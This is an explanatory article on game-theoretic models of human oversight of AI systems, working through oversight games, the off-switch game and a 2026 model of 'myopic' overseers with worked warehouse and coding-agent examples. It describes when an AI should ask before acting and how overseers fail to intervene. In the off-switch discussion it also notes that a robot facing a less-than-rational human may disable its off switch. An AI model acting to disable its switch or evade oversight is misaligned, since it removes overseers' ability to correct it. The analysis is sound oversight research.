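# Myopic and forward-looking human oversight of AI proposals in repeated games

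## What an oversight game is and what makes an overseer myopic

An oversight game is a mathematical model of a person supervising an AI system that acts on her behalf. In each round, the system proposes an action, which either goes ahead at once or goes to the supervisor, who can allow it or intervene. Researchers use these models to work out when the system should defer, when the supervisor should check, and what goes wrong when the two know different things. The models use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

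Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a chief executive with no technical training who supervises an AI coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the authentication module, the code that logs users in. While reading the codebase, it has found a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations run in the wrong order. The rewrite would expose the bug, and under heavy load some users would fail to log in. The executive can't see any of this, but she will later see the login-failure rate and the complaints. She also knows how much she minds such failures, which the agent doesn't know. She may care about reliability more than performance, or the reverse.

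Each side therefore holds private information, something it knows and the other cannot observe.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

Tong takes the rules of the game from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). A trained system that stays fixed during the game generates a proposal. The AI can then play, executing the proposal itself, or ask, submitting it to the overseer. The overseer can trust, letting the proposal run, or oversee, correcting or stopping it.

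| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | Proposal runs | Proposal runs |
| **AI asks** | Proposal runs, less the cost of asking | Overseer corrects or stops the proposal, less the costs of asking and overseeing |

The overseer cannot override a play. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too expensive or infeasible, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask. In Tong's version, asking always carries a penalty (for the interruption and delay, for example), while overseeing carries one only when the AI has asked and she steps in.

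The overseer and the AI choose at the same time. The overseer decides whether she is willing to oversee before she learns whether the AI has asked, like an executive who decides on Monday to approve whatever comes in that week. Overman and Bayati defend this by arguing that people cannot watch every decision in real time, so they make the choice implicitly anyway.

Shutdown is permanent in Overman and Bayati's game but lasts only one round in Tong's. In that round the proposal does not run and the round is worth zero before costs. The next round brings a new proposal. If the executive says no, she gives up one rewrite but keeps the agent. She also sees no outcome that round, so she gets no operational data from it.

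### Beliefs, payoffs and equilibrium

Before the AI does anything, the overseer holds some probability that the proposal is harmful. This is her prior belief, and the symbol for it here is q, the harm belief. After she observes something relevant she should hold a revised probability, the posterior belief. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

P(harmful | ask) = q · P(ask | harmful) / [q · P(ask | harmful) + (1 − q) · P(ask | harmless)]

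As an invented example, let q be 0.3, and suppose the agent asks about every harmful proposal and one in ten harmless ones. Out of 100 proposals, it asks about all 30 harmful ones and 7 of the 70 harmless ones. An ask then comes from a harmful proposal 30 times in 37, so her belief that the proposal is harmful should rise from 30% to 81%. If the agent asked about everything, she would learn nothing from an ask and stay at 30%. If it asked only about harmful proposals, and both players understood this, an ask would be credible and would raise her belief to 100%.

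The AI also has a belief, called the preference belief, b, which is its probability that the human is the type who would want a harmful proposal stopped.

In most of the models below, both players receive the same payoff, which reflects what the human values. The AI has no separate goal, so any failure comes from what the players know and how they reason about each other. Each player tries to maximise the expected payoff, which is the average payoff over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

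A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rules, one per player, such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. When players have private information, the usual concept is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player also correctly predicts how the other's actions depend on what the other knows. The team optimum is the pair of rules with the highest expected shared payoff, and players who share a payoff can still fail to reach it. Suppose the executive always trusts and the agent always plays. Asking would only lower the payoff, since the executive would approve anyway. The executive gains nothing by becoming willing to oversee, since the agent never asks. These rules therefore form an equilibrium, though a bad one if the hidden harm is large enough.

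A game with many rounds also has a discount factor, γ, which is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. At γ = 0.9, a loss next round counts for 90% as much as the same loss this round, and a loss ten rounds away counts for about 35%. At γ = 0, only the current round counts.

### From a human who knows everything to one who doesn't

The early models gave the human the better information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a game of many rounds in which a human and a robot earn the same reward, and only the human knows the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate rule and updates by watching her. Both see the state of the world. "Inverse reinforcement learning" is the older technique of inferring what someone wants from what she does. The cooperative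 part, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, is that she now has a reason to behave informatively, because a robot that understands her is more useful to her. (Researchers have since renamed these models "assistance games", according to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*.)

The human in this framework has nothing to learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) call her "a full information agent" and use this property to exponentially reduce the computation needed to solve the game. But if she already knows everything the robot knows, it can't matter whether she reads its signals correctly.

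The same four researchers then reduced the problem to a single round about shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce the action and wait for her decision. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this structure explicit by having "Nature" draw U at the start.

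Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 (invented figures again). Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If it waits, a rational human permits the action when U is +10 and blocks it when U is −10, which is worth 6. Waiting beats the next best option by 4. In general the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

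where π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could fall on either side of zero. Her verdict is free information about the sign of U.

The result weakens as the human becomes less reliable. A robot that is certain about U should defer only to a perfectly rational human, because any mistake of hers is pure loss. For a human who errs at random, mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

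Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her verdicts track the real value of the action. The second is the harm her corrections would do if they were unrelated to that value. Their example of the second term being larger is a self-driving car with a toddler on board. The car knows that it should drive safely to preschool, so the toddler should not have an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different approach and reaches a compatible conclusion. A robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human is less than rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

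Critics questioned the assumptions. *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about a reply by Carey, argues for systems that obey shutdown commands even if the designers get the prior or reward function wrong, as long as one small verified module works. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results also require human feedback to carry no penalty, which matters here because Tong penalizes every ask.

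For the coding agent, though, the weak point is that the human must know U, which the executive doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow in a footnote that the two players may know different things about the world, but they have in mind a robot that lacks some fact the human has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side observations that the other cannot see, and found that even with a rational human the best joint plan sometimes has the AI act without her. Overman and Bayati's game has many rounds but no private information. Tong's game can repeat and gives both sides private information. Nature draws both hidden facts once, at the start, and they stay the same from round to round.

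| Model | What the human knows | What the AI knows and she does not | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Her own values and the state of the world | Nothing | Many |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | What the action is worth to her | Nothing | One |
| Partially observable off-switch game (Garber and colleagues) | Her own observation | Its own observation | One |
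| Oversight Game (Overman and Bayati) | Everything in the model | Nothing | Many |
| Two-sided oversight game (Tong) | What she values | Whether the proposal is harmful | One or many |

### Two ways of being myopic

When the AI knows something that the overseer doesn't, its decision to ask can be informative. Tong calls an overseer "myopic" if she judges the proposal on her prior belief and infers nothing from being asked. Even a sensible overseer might do this if nobody told her what an ask means, or if the interface doesn't present it as a warning.

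"Myopic" has a different meaning in most writing on repeated decisions, where a myopic player looks only at the current round's payoff and ignores what today's choice teaches or changes for later. Much of the confusion around myopic oversight comes from merging this myopia about time with myopia about information, though a person can easily have one without the other.

Suppose an executive is patient and plans ahead. She steps in on small matters early so that the agent learns what she cares about, and she keeps outage records to help her judge next year's proposals. But she wrongly believes that the agent sends its requests on a timer. When it asks about the authentication rewrite, her belief that the rewrite is harmful stays at 0.3, and she approves if that is low enough. She is myopic only about information, and making her more patient would not help because she would treat the request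 as noise at any discount factor.

A second executive reads asks perfectly well. She understands that this one means a hidden bug, and she puts the damage at 50 in lost goodwill against 60 for the trouble of stepping in. So she lets the rewrite run and saves 10. As a decision about this round it is correct. But in Tong's model an override is the main way for the AI to learn what the human values, and she has passed up the chance to show that she minds login failures. If that lesson had even a 1% chance of averting a loss of 5,000 next round, then at γ = 0.9 it was worth 45. She is myopic about time only. (The figures are again invented.)

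The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, contains an example of the second kind, although its human demonstrates rather than oversees. She and a robot make paperclips and staples. She makes two items first, and the robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that she favours staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, her items would have been worth 1.00, but the robot would have inferred that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. Making two staples gains her 0.02 on her own turn and loses her 4.1 on the robot's. (The payoffs follow from the paper's setup by arithmetic.)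 She doesn't need to infer what the robot knows, because it has no private information.

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes an error in economics closely related to myopia about information. Players correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. In one example, a used car has a fixed price of $1,000. The seller knows whether it is a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The buyer thinks each is equally likely. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A buyer who ignores this values the car at $1,500 and buys a lemon.

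Eyster and Rabin measure the neglect with a number χ between 0 and 1. Applied to a credible ask, their formula gives the overseer a posterior harm belief of 1 − χ(1 − q). With q = 0.3, this belief rises to 1 for a fully rational overseer (χ = 0) and to 0.65 for an overseer with χ = 0.5, but stays at 0.3 for Tong's myopic overseer (χ = 1). Eyster and Rabin report that, with one exception, any value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fits the experiments they analysed better than full rationality does. This is decent evidence that people neglect this kind of information to some degree, but weaker evidence that they neglect all of it, so Tong's rule is probably best read as the extreme case.

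The timing of the overseer's decision may also matter. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) models players who draw inferences from actions they have seen but overlook what a hypothetical action would reveal. Tong's overseer commits before she sees whether the AI has asked, so the request is still hypothetical to her, and under this model she would overlook what it reveals. An executive who decides after seeing the request might do better.

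The overseer who follows Tong's "myopic" rule is chiefly myopic about information. The rule first appears in a one-round game, where there is no future to neglect. In the repeated version, she is also myopic about the future, because she makes each choice on that round's payoff alone. She does learn from past outcomes, and in one variant from past asks, but she can use what she learns only from the next round on. Tong's central result, that an overseer can decline to step in exactly when the AI knows the proposal is harmful, comes from the one-round game and so involves only myopia about information.

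## One round: why a myopic overseer declines oversight that would help

Tong uses a warehouse robot to illustrate the one-round game. A floor operator, who manages safety and throughput but knows nothing about robotics, supervises a mobile arm that picks items from shelves. The robot proposes to fetch an item from the top shelf at high speed. Its depth cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grasp would topple the stack into the aisle. The operator can't read the sensors, and the rack looks sound from the floor.

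### The payoffs

The condition of the shelf fixes how likely each outcome is, and the operator's values fix what each outcome is worth.

| What the operator sees | Probability if the shelf is unsound | Probability if it is sound | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | 70% | 0% | −1,000 |
| Item drops, minor spill | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 10% | 5% | 0 |
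| Pick 30% faster, no incident | 0% | 80% | +500 |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | 0% | 15% | +200 |

The payoff from letting the proposal run is each probability times the matching value, added up:

Unsound: 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) + 0.10 × 0 = −840

Sound: 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 + 0.05 × 0 = +430

The robot knows which column of probabilities applies and the operator knows the values, but neither knows what the other knows. Tong writes the two payoffs as f1H = −840 and f1L = +430, where H stands for the harmful case, L for the harmless one, and 1 for the type of operator who minds a fall. For a type 0 operator, the retrieval is never worth less than zero, even from an unsound shelf. Tong gives no figures for her because she never wants the robot stopped. Below, "the operator" means type 1 unless stated otherwise.

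Before the robot inspects anything, both players put the chance of an unsound shelf at q = 0.30. The robot assigns probability b = 0.5 to the operator being type 1. Asking costs 100 and overseeing costs nothing.

### What each side works out

A myopic operator judges the retrieval on her prior belief:

0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = 301 − 252 = +49

The average is positive, so she trusts. In general she intervenes only if the expected payoff falls below the cost of overseeing taken as a loss, that is, if (1 − q) · f1L + q · f1H < −c_ov. Solving for q gives the threshold

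q* = (f1L + c_ov) / (f1L − f1H) = 430 / 1,270 ≈ 0.34

Her belief of 0.30 is just under the threshold. The robot knows her rule, so it can work out that if it asks, she will let the retrieval run anyway and the team will be 100 worse off. It therefore plays without asking, and the load falls.

Tong finds the team optimum by comparing the sets of shelves that the robot could ask about, and with these payoffs there are four. If the robot never asks, nothing changes and the gain is zero. If it asks about every shelf, the operator learns nothing from an ask, so she still expects +49 and trusts, and the team loses the 100. If it asks only about sound shelves, she has no reason to stop anything, and the team loses 100 in 70% of cases, or 70 on average. If it asks only about unsound shelves, she learns from an ask that the shelf is unsound and stops the retrieval. Only this last policy brings a gain.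 Asking at random about some shelves can't beat it, because Tong shows that the team's gain is a convex function of the asking probabilities, and such a function is largest where each probability is 0 or 1.

Whether the gain is worth the trouble depends on b. A robot that has found an unsound shelf pays 100 for certain and saves 840 if the operator is the type who minds. It should ask if b · (−f1H − c_ov) > c_ask, so its threshold is

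b* = c_ask / (−f1H − c_ov) = 100 / 840 ≈ 0.12

The prior q doesn't appear because the robot makes this choice after it has seen the shelf, and the operator, once an ask has told her what the robot saw, no longer needs her prior either. How rare unsound shelves are affects only how often the policy pays off. The expected gain over never asking is

q · [b · (−f1H − c_ov) − c_ask] = 0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96

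The myopic rule loses that same amount in a round. Out of 100 warehouses like this one, 15 would have an unsound shelf and an operator who minds, and asking would save each of them 740 after costs. Another 15 would have an unsound shelf and an operator who doesn't mind, and each would waste 100 by asking.

The avoidable-harm region, Tong's "slab", is the set of beliefs with b above 0.12 and q at or below 0.34. In the team optimum, the robot asks about unsound shelves whenever b is above 0.12. Under the myopic rule, it asks only when q is also above 0.34. In the slab, the robot knows that the shelf is unsound and has good reason to think the operator would want to know, yet nobody stops the grasp.

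The loss doesn't fade as q approaches the threshold from below. It grows to about 108 and then drops to zero. An operator who put the risk at 0.35 would expect −14.5 from the retrieval and would be ready to step in, still without reading anything into an ask. The robot would then ask about unsound shelves and nothing else, exactly as in the team optimum. So an operator who overestimated a true risk of 30% as 35% would do better than one who had it right. (Tong doesn't draw this out, but it follows from the payoffs.)

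More severe harm doesn't necessarily protect her. If a fall cost 8,400 and 4% of shelves were unsound, she would expect about +77 and still trust, and the loss from myopia would rise to 164. But she trusts only when the gains from sound shelves cover the losses from unsound ones, so with free oversight the expected loss always stays below b × 430, or 215 a round. A charge of 100 for overseeing enlarges the problem by raising q* to 0.42, because she needs more cause for alarm, and shrinks it by raising b* to about 0.14, because the robot has less to gain from asking.

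### Judging the proposal as if the robot had asked

The +49 is the correct average over all retrievals, but she is wrong to use it for this decision. Her choice makes no difference when the robot plays, because she can't override a play and being willing to oversee doesn't lower her payoff unless the robot asks. She should therefore average only over the retrievals the robot asks about, even though in Tong's game she has to commit before she learns whether it has asked. If it asks only about unsound shelves, that average is −840.

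*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) describes the same mistake in an election between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive. Everyone prefers the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that it is high. If all the other uninformed voters choose the status quo, an uninformed voter would be wrong to follow those odds and do the same. Her vote can change the result only when somebody else has voted for the alternative. Only an informed voter who knew that the cost was low would have done that, so the alternative is better whenever her vote matters.

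She can't just switch sides, because if all the uninformed voters switched, each would want to switch back. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's solution is for them to abstain and leave the result to the informed voters. In the warehouse, the operator leaves the result to the better-informed robot by being willing to oversee. If she will stop whatever the robot asks about, the robot makes the decision, since the retrieval runs when it plays and doesn't when it asks. An operator who always trusts makes the robot's knowledge of the bracket useless, though she may feel that she is deferring to its expertise.

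Even when everyone wants the same thing, each person still needs to ask what must be true for their choice to matter. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks analysed majority votes among people who all want the better of two options, and found that it isn't rational for everybody to vote on their own information alone.

Ignoring the AI's choice doesn't always lower the payoff, however. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on 2.0. If the assistant always waits for her, the best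 she can do is refuse on 1.0 and approve on 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if she keeps to that policy but the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication, because she can infer from being consulted that the code is modern.

But she doesn't need the message. On version 1.0 she expects −1 from unknown code and refuses, and on 2.0 she expects +2 and approves. She would make the same choices if she knew the code was modern, so a user who inferred nothing from being consulted would also get the full 1.75. Myopia about information does harm only when what the overseer could infer from being consulted would have changed her decision, as it would in the warehouse example.

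### Two equilibria in one game

The operator's rule is easy to describe as an error, but the robot's behaviour helps to sustain it. Tong compares the team optimum with a fixed myopic rule and doesn't list the game's equilibria. With the warehouse payoffs there are at least two. The table gives the team's expected gain over never asking, for an operator who, if she is type 1, either always trusts or always stops what the robot asks about. (Type 0 trusts throughout.)

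| | Operator trusts | Operator stops the proposal when asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot never asks** | 0 | 0 |
| **Robot asks about unsound shelves only** | −30 | +96 |

"Never ask, always trust" is an equilibrium here for the same reason as in the example of the executive and her coding agent. If only the robot changed its strategy and started asking about unsound shelves, it would lose 100 in 30% of cases and gain nothing, which gives the −30.

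The team optimum is also an equilibrium. If the robot stopped asking, it would give up the 96. If it also asked about sound shelves, each ask would lower the payoff and lead the operator to stop a good retrieval. If the operator went back to trusting, she would turn +96 into −30. The team optimum has to be an equilibrium because both players receive the same payoff, so any change that helped one of them would raise the team's payoff above its maximum. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, uses simple properties of common-interest games to show that theorems about naive juries automatically have versions for strategic ones.

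Retraining one side therefore isn't enough. An operator who has learned to respect asks gains nothing if the robot no longer sends them, and sending them to an operator who dismisses them makes things slightly worse. The bad equilibrium isn't very stable, though. The operator is indifferent in it because being willing to respond doesn't lower her payoff, and asking can be worthwhile for the robot even if she might not respond. If s is the probability that a type 1 operator would respond, asking about unsound shelves gains 126s − 30, so the robot should try it once s is above about 24%.

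Economists call this problem cheap talk when messages are free. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) states that every such game has a "babbling equilibrium" in which messages carry no information. The sender has no reason to choose messages carefully if the listener ignores them, and the listener is right to ignore messages that aren't chosen carefully. An informative equilibrium may also exist, and Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007) gives two necessary conditions for it. Senders with different information must want different responses, and the two parties must have some interests in common. The warehouse meets the first condition because a robot facing a sound shelf wants the retrieval to run and, with type 1 in charge, a robot facing an unsound shelf wants it stopped. It meets the second because the two parties' payoffs are identical.

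Meeting the conditions makes an informative equilibrium possible, but the players may not reach it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, criticise economists both for assuming that communication generally leads to efficient results and for assuming that nobody believes free messages. The first assumption is riskier for oversight, because it would lead a designer to add an ask button and assume the problem is solved.

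### Should she believe an ask that nobody explained?

Tong's remedy is to make asks credible through a commonly understood protocol. But an ask in this game isn't quite cheap talk because it costs 100, so the operator can draw inferences from it even if nobody has explained the protocol to her.

Suppose the players are in the "never ask, always trust" equilibrium and the operator unexpectedly receives an ask. A robot with a sound shelf could only have lost by sending it. The team loses 100 if she trusts, and it also loses the value of a good pick if she stops the retrieval. A robot with an unsound shelf gains 320 on average if an operator of type 1 would respond by stopping. So she should conclude that the shelf is unsound. Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, presented in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signaling* (2024), formalises this reasoning. Under the criterion, the receiver of an unexpected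 signal should rule out any sender who could not have done better by sending it, however she responded. "Never ask, always trust" fails this test whenever b is above b*.

The criterion assumes that the receiver sees the signal before she acts, whereas Tong's operator commits beforehand. A similar argument works under Tong's timing. Asking about a sound shelf is worse for the robot than playing, whatever the operator does, so she can assume that it never will. The robot then either never asks or asks only about unsound shelves. Being willing to stop the retrieval makes no difference if the robot never asks and helps if it asks about unsound shelves, so she may as well be willing. The robot can follow this reasoning too, and once it expects her to be willing, it asks about unsound shelves, which leaves only the team optimum. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and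 colleagues (2022) apply a related procedure, deleting dominated strategies round by round, to a class of cheap-talk games with free messages, and also find that a single equilibrium survives.

In this game, then, she should believe the robot when it asks, and the myopic rule is a mistake even without prior agreement. This requires her to know that asking carries a penalty for the robot, that the robot wants what she wants, and that it chooses sensibly when to ask. An AI with interests of its own could ask for other reasons. The first step of the argument would also be weaker if asking carried no penalty, since a robot with a sound shelf would lose nothing by asking an operator who always trusts. A designer who removes the penalty makes asking worthwhile in more cases but also removes part of the operator's reason to take it seriously.

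### When ignoring the ask is reasonable

Tong's conditions for the myopic rule, such as an unexplained protocol or an interface that hides the signal, are easy to meet. The executive with the coding agent might see the same "Approve?" box for the dangerous rewrite as for a renamed file, so she couldn't tell from the screen that the agent had chosen to consult her this time.

Garber and colleagues study nearly the same rule under the name "A-unaware", for a human who ignores the choice of the assistant, A. They defend it partly as realistic psychology. In "level-k" models of reasoning, a level-0 player acts at random, and a player at any higher level responds to one at some lower level. The unaware human corresponds to level 1, and Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which most people who can't coordinate in advance reason at level 1 or 2. They also defend the rule because it takes little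 computation, whereas they prove that finding the best joint plan in their game is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. They also find that giving an unaware human better information can lower the team's payoff, so briefing her more fully isn't a safe substitute for teaching her what an ask means.

However, neglect explains the warehouse failure only if it is almost total. On Eyster and Rabin's measure of neglect, χ, the operator's belief after a credible ask exceeds q* for any χ below about 0.94. An operator who overlooked nine-tenths of what the ask revealed would still step in, as long as she saw it before deciding. Ordinary inattention to other people's knowledge is therefore a poor explanation. It is more likely that overseers never recognize the asks as asks, or that the asks really do convey little information.

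Many asks may carry little information because a rule requires them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It recommends settling in advance where a person must decide, with closer checks on actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to undo. This is sensible, but if an agent must ask before every database change, its asking reveals nothing about a particular change. If the warehouse required the robot to ask about all top-shelf retrievals, the operator's belief should stay at 0.30 and she should approve. The myopic rule and Bayes' rule would then give the same answer.

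Mixed cases are more common and less clear. Suppose the robot asks about every unsound shelf and, because of such rules, some fraction of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, an ask should still change the operator's mind as long as that fraction is below about 84%. Counting the good retrievals she would stop, the policy is a net benefit only below about 44%. These limits are generous because Tong's operator starts so close to her threshold. When harm is rarer, the robot has to ask more selectively. If 5% of shelves were unsound, an ask would stop changing her mind once the robot also asked about 10% of the sound ones, and the policy would stop being a net benefit at about 5%. Tong suggests making asks scarce so that they are informative. A simpler fix might be to label mandatory approvals differently from the agent's own warnings, so that the approvals don't make the warnings less informative.

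### How far the one-round results reach

The thresholds q* and b* apply to a game with two kinds of shelf and two kinds of operator. Tong's general result allows any finite number of each, but solving the game then means searching every combination of AI types that might ask and human types that might oversee. With several grades of damage, the operator might learn from an ask only that the shelf is in one of the worse grades, and the operator's prior could matter again.

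Tong also assumes that the two hidden facts are independent, but they may not be. Operators who care about safety probably maintain their racks better. If so, a robot that finds a collapsed bracket has some evidence that its operator doesn't mind falls. If only 10% of operators with unsound shelves were type 1, the robot shouldn't ask, even with b at 0.5 overall. Tong leaves correlated beliefs as an open problem.

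The players also have few options. In the warehouse example, the operator can accept or stop a retrieval, but she can't order a slower grasp or override a play. If she could override a play, her choice would also matter when the robot was silent, and reasoning as if it had asked would no longer be enough. The robot can't cancel its own proposal, unlike the robot in the off-switch game. This restriction matters because, if an operator of type 0 valued the risky retrieval at less than 200, a robot that could cancel it would do better by cancelling than by asking.

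None of the figures come from real warehouses, so the 96 illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size. The model also assumes that the operator knows exactly how outcomes are distributed for sound and unsound shelves, which someone with no robotics background probably wouldn't know. Her belief stays at 0.30 because the model covers a single round, though a fallen stack would presumably change it before the next retrieval.

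## Many rounds: what the myopic rule costs and when it corrects itself

The one-round game ends when the load falls, so the operator never uses what she learned from the accident. Tong also analyses a repeated game in which the hidden fault stays the same from round to round. Each outcome is then evidence about the next proposal. An overseer who starts in the avoidable-harm region can leave it in two ways. Harmful outcomes can raise her belief above q*, or the AI can ask even when it knows she will trust this round, so that she is ready to step in next round.

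### Learning from outcomes

Tong calls the first route passive learning. While the overseer's belief is at or below q*, the AI plays every round because asking would be wasted, and the overseer watches what happens.

Suppose a coding agent deploys one change a day. A clean day is worth +1 to the executive and an incident is worth −20. An agent with a hidden fault causes an incident on 10% of days, and a sound agent on 2%. (The figures are invented.) The average day is then worth:

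Faulty: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × (−20) = −1.10

Sound: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−20) = +0.58

If overseeing is free, q* is 0.58 / 1.68, or about 0.345. The executive starts with q at 0.05, so she trusts the agent. If the agent is faulty, she loses 1.1 a day on average until her belief passes 0.345.

Her belief is easiest to follow as odds, q / (1 − q). By Bayes' rule, each outcome multiplies the odds by the probability of that outcome from a faulty agent, divided by its probability from a sound one. An incident multiplies them by 5 (10% over 2%), and a clean day by about 0.918 (90% over 98%). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an incident adds 1.609 to her log-odds and a clean day subtracts 0.085. Her log-odds start at −2.944 and have to rise above −0.640. The distance between these two values, L, is 2.304 here.

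With a faulty agent, her average step per day is

η = 0.10 × 1.609 − 0.90 × 0.085 ≈ 0.084

This is the information rate. In general it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of outcomes:

η = Σ P(o | harmful) · ln[P(o | harmful) / P(o | harmless)], summed over the outcomes o

It is zero if harmful and harmless proposals produce the same outcomes equally often, and it grows as the outcomes become easier to tell apart.

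Tong bounds the expected number of rounds with Wald's identity, a standard result about random walks. The average distance covered by the time the walk stops equals the average step times the average number of steps. Her walk stops when it first goes past L. The last step carries it beyond the line by some amount, which can't be more than M, the largest upward step that a single outcome can produce. So η times the expected number of rounds lies between L and L + M, which gives

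L/η ≤ expected rounds ≤ (L + M)/η

For the executive, M is the 1.609 from an incident, so the average wait before she is ready to step in is between about 27 and 46 days. At 1.1 a day, her expected loss over that time is between about 30 and 51. Adding up the possible sequences of incidents gives an average wait of about 34 days and an expected loss of about 38.

How long she keeps trusting a faulty agent varies widely around the average. One incident at the start raises her belief only to 21%, so she keeps trusting. Two incidents within the first 12 days are enough to make her stop, and with a faulty agent that happens about a third of the time. But in about 18% of cases she still trusts the agent after 52 days, because the incidents were too far apart and the clean days between them reassured her.

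The bounds change slowly with her initial confidence, because L depends on the logarithm of her odds. If she started at 1% instead of 5%, the bounds would rise by about 20 days, to 47 and 66. The information rate matters much more. Suppose incidents were 100 times rarer and 100 times worse, occurring on 0.1% of days with a faulty agent and 0.02% with a sound one, at −2,000 each. A faulty agent would still lose her about 1 a day on average, but η would fall to about 0.0008 and the bounds would become roughly 3,000 and 5,000 days. Passive learning is therefore slowest for rare disasters, which are probably what people most want oversight for.

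The bounds also assume that she sees each outcome, connects it to the agent and knows the two incident rates. These assumptions don't always hold. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only when they were explicitly told the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them no more than one that had always been wrong. Similarly, an executive who saw the outage figures but never linked them to the agent's changes would keep her belief at 0.05 however many incidents there were.

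Sound agents have incidents too, and by the same arithmetic about 6% of them would at some point have enough bad luck to push her belief above q*. In Tong's game this does no lasting damage, because a sound agent has no reason to ask and she can't override a play. Its changes keep going ahead, and the clean days bring her belief back down.

### Asking when she will trust anyway

Asking an overseer who is going to trust is a waste in a single round, but over many rounds it can become worthwhile by changing what she believes.

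Tong studies a simple policy of this kind, in which the AI asks in every round when its proposal is harmful and never asks when it is harmless. In round one, the overseer has already decided to trust the AI based on her old belief, so the harmful proposal runs. She then sees that the AI asked, and since only an AI with a harmful proposal would have done so, her belief that the proposal is harmful rises to 1. From round two on, she stops whatever the AI asks about if she is the type who minds the harm. Here is what the warehouse team receives when the shelf is unsound, where v is the value of the risky retrieval to an operator who doesn't mind a fall.

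| | Round one | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1 operator, robot always asks** | −940 | −100 |
| **Type 1 operator, robot always plays** | −840 | −840 |
| **Type 0 operator, robot always asks** | v − 100 | v − 100 |
| **Type 0 operator, robot always plays** | v | v |

Asking costs 100 in every round, starting now. With a type 1 operator it avoids a loss of 840 in every round, starting with the next one. Weighting the types by b and discounting at γ, the gain over perpetual play is

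[b · γ · (−f1H − c_ov) − c_ask] / (1 − γ)

This is positive when b exceeds a new threshold:

b** = c_ask / [γ · (−f1H − c_ov)] = b* / γ

The division by γ accounts for the delay. Each ask brings a loss in the current round, while the harm it helps to avoid would come a round later, so the AI needs to be a little more confident that the operator minds. In the warehouse at γ = 0.95, the threshold rises only from 0.119 to 0.125. With b at 0.5, the gain is (0.5 × 0.95 × 840 − 100) / 0.05, or 5,980. For an impatient team with γ = 0.5, the threshold would be 0.24.

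The gain of 5,980 is deliberately lower than it could be, because Tong's robot keeps asking a type 0 operator forever. If she trusts in round two, when she knows the shelf is unsound, she has already revealed that she doesn't mind. If the robot stopped asking after that answer, the gain would be about 6,880.

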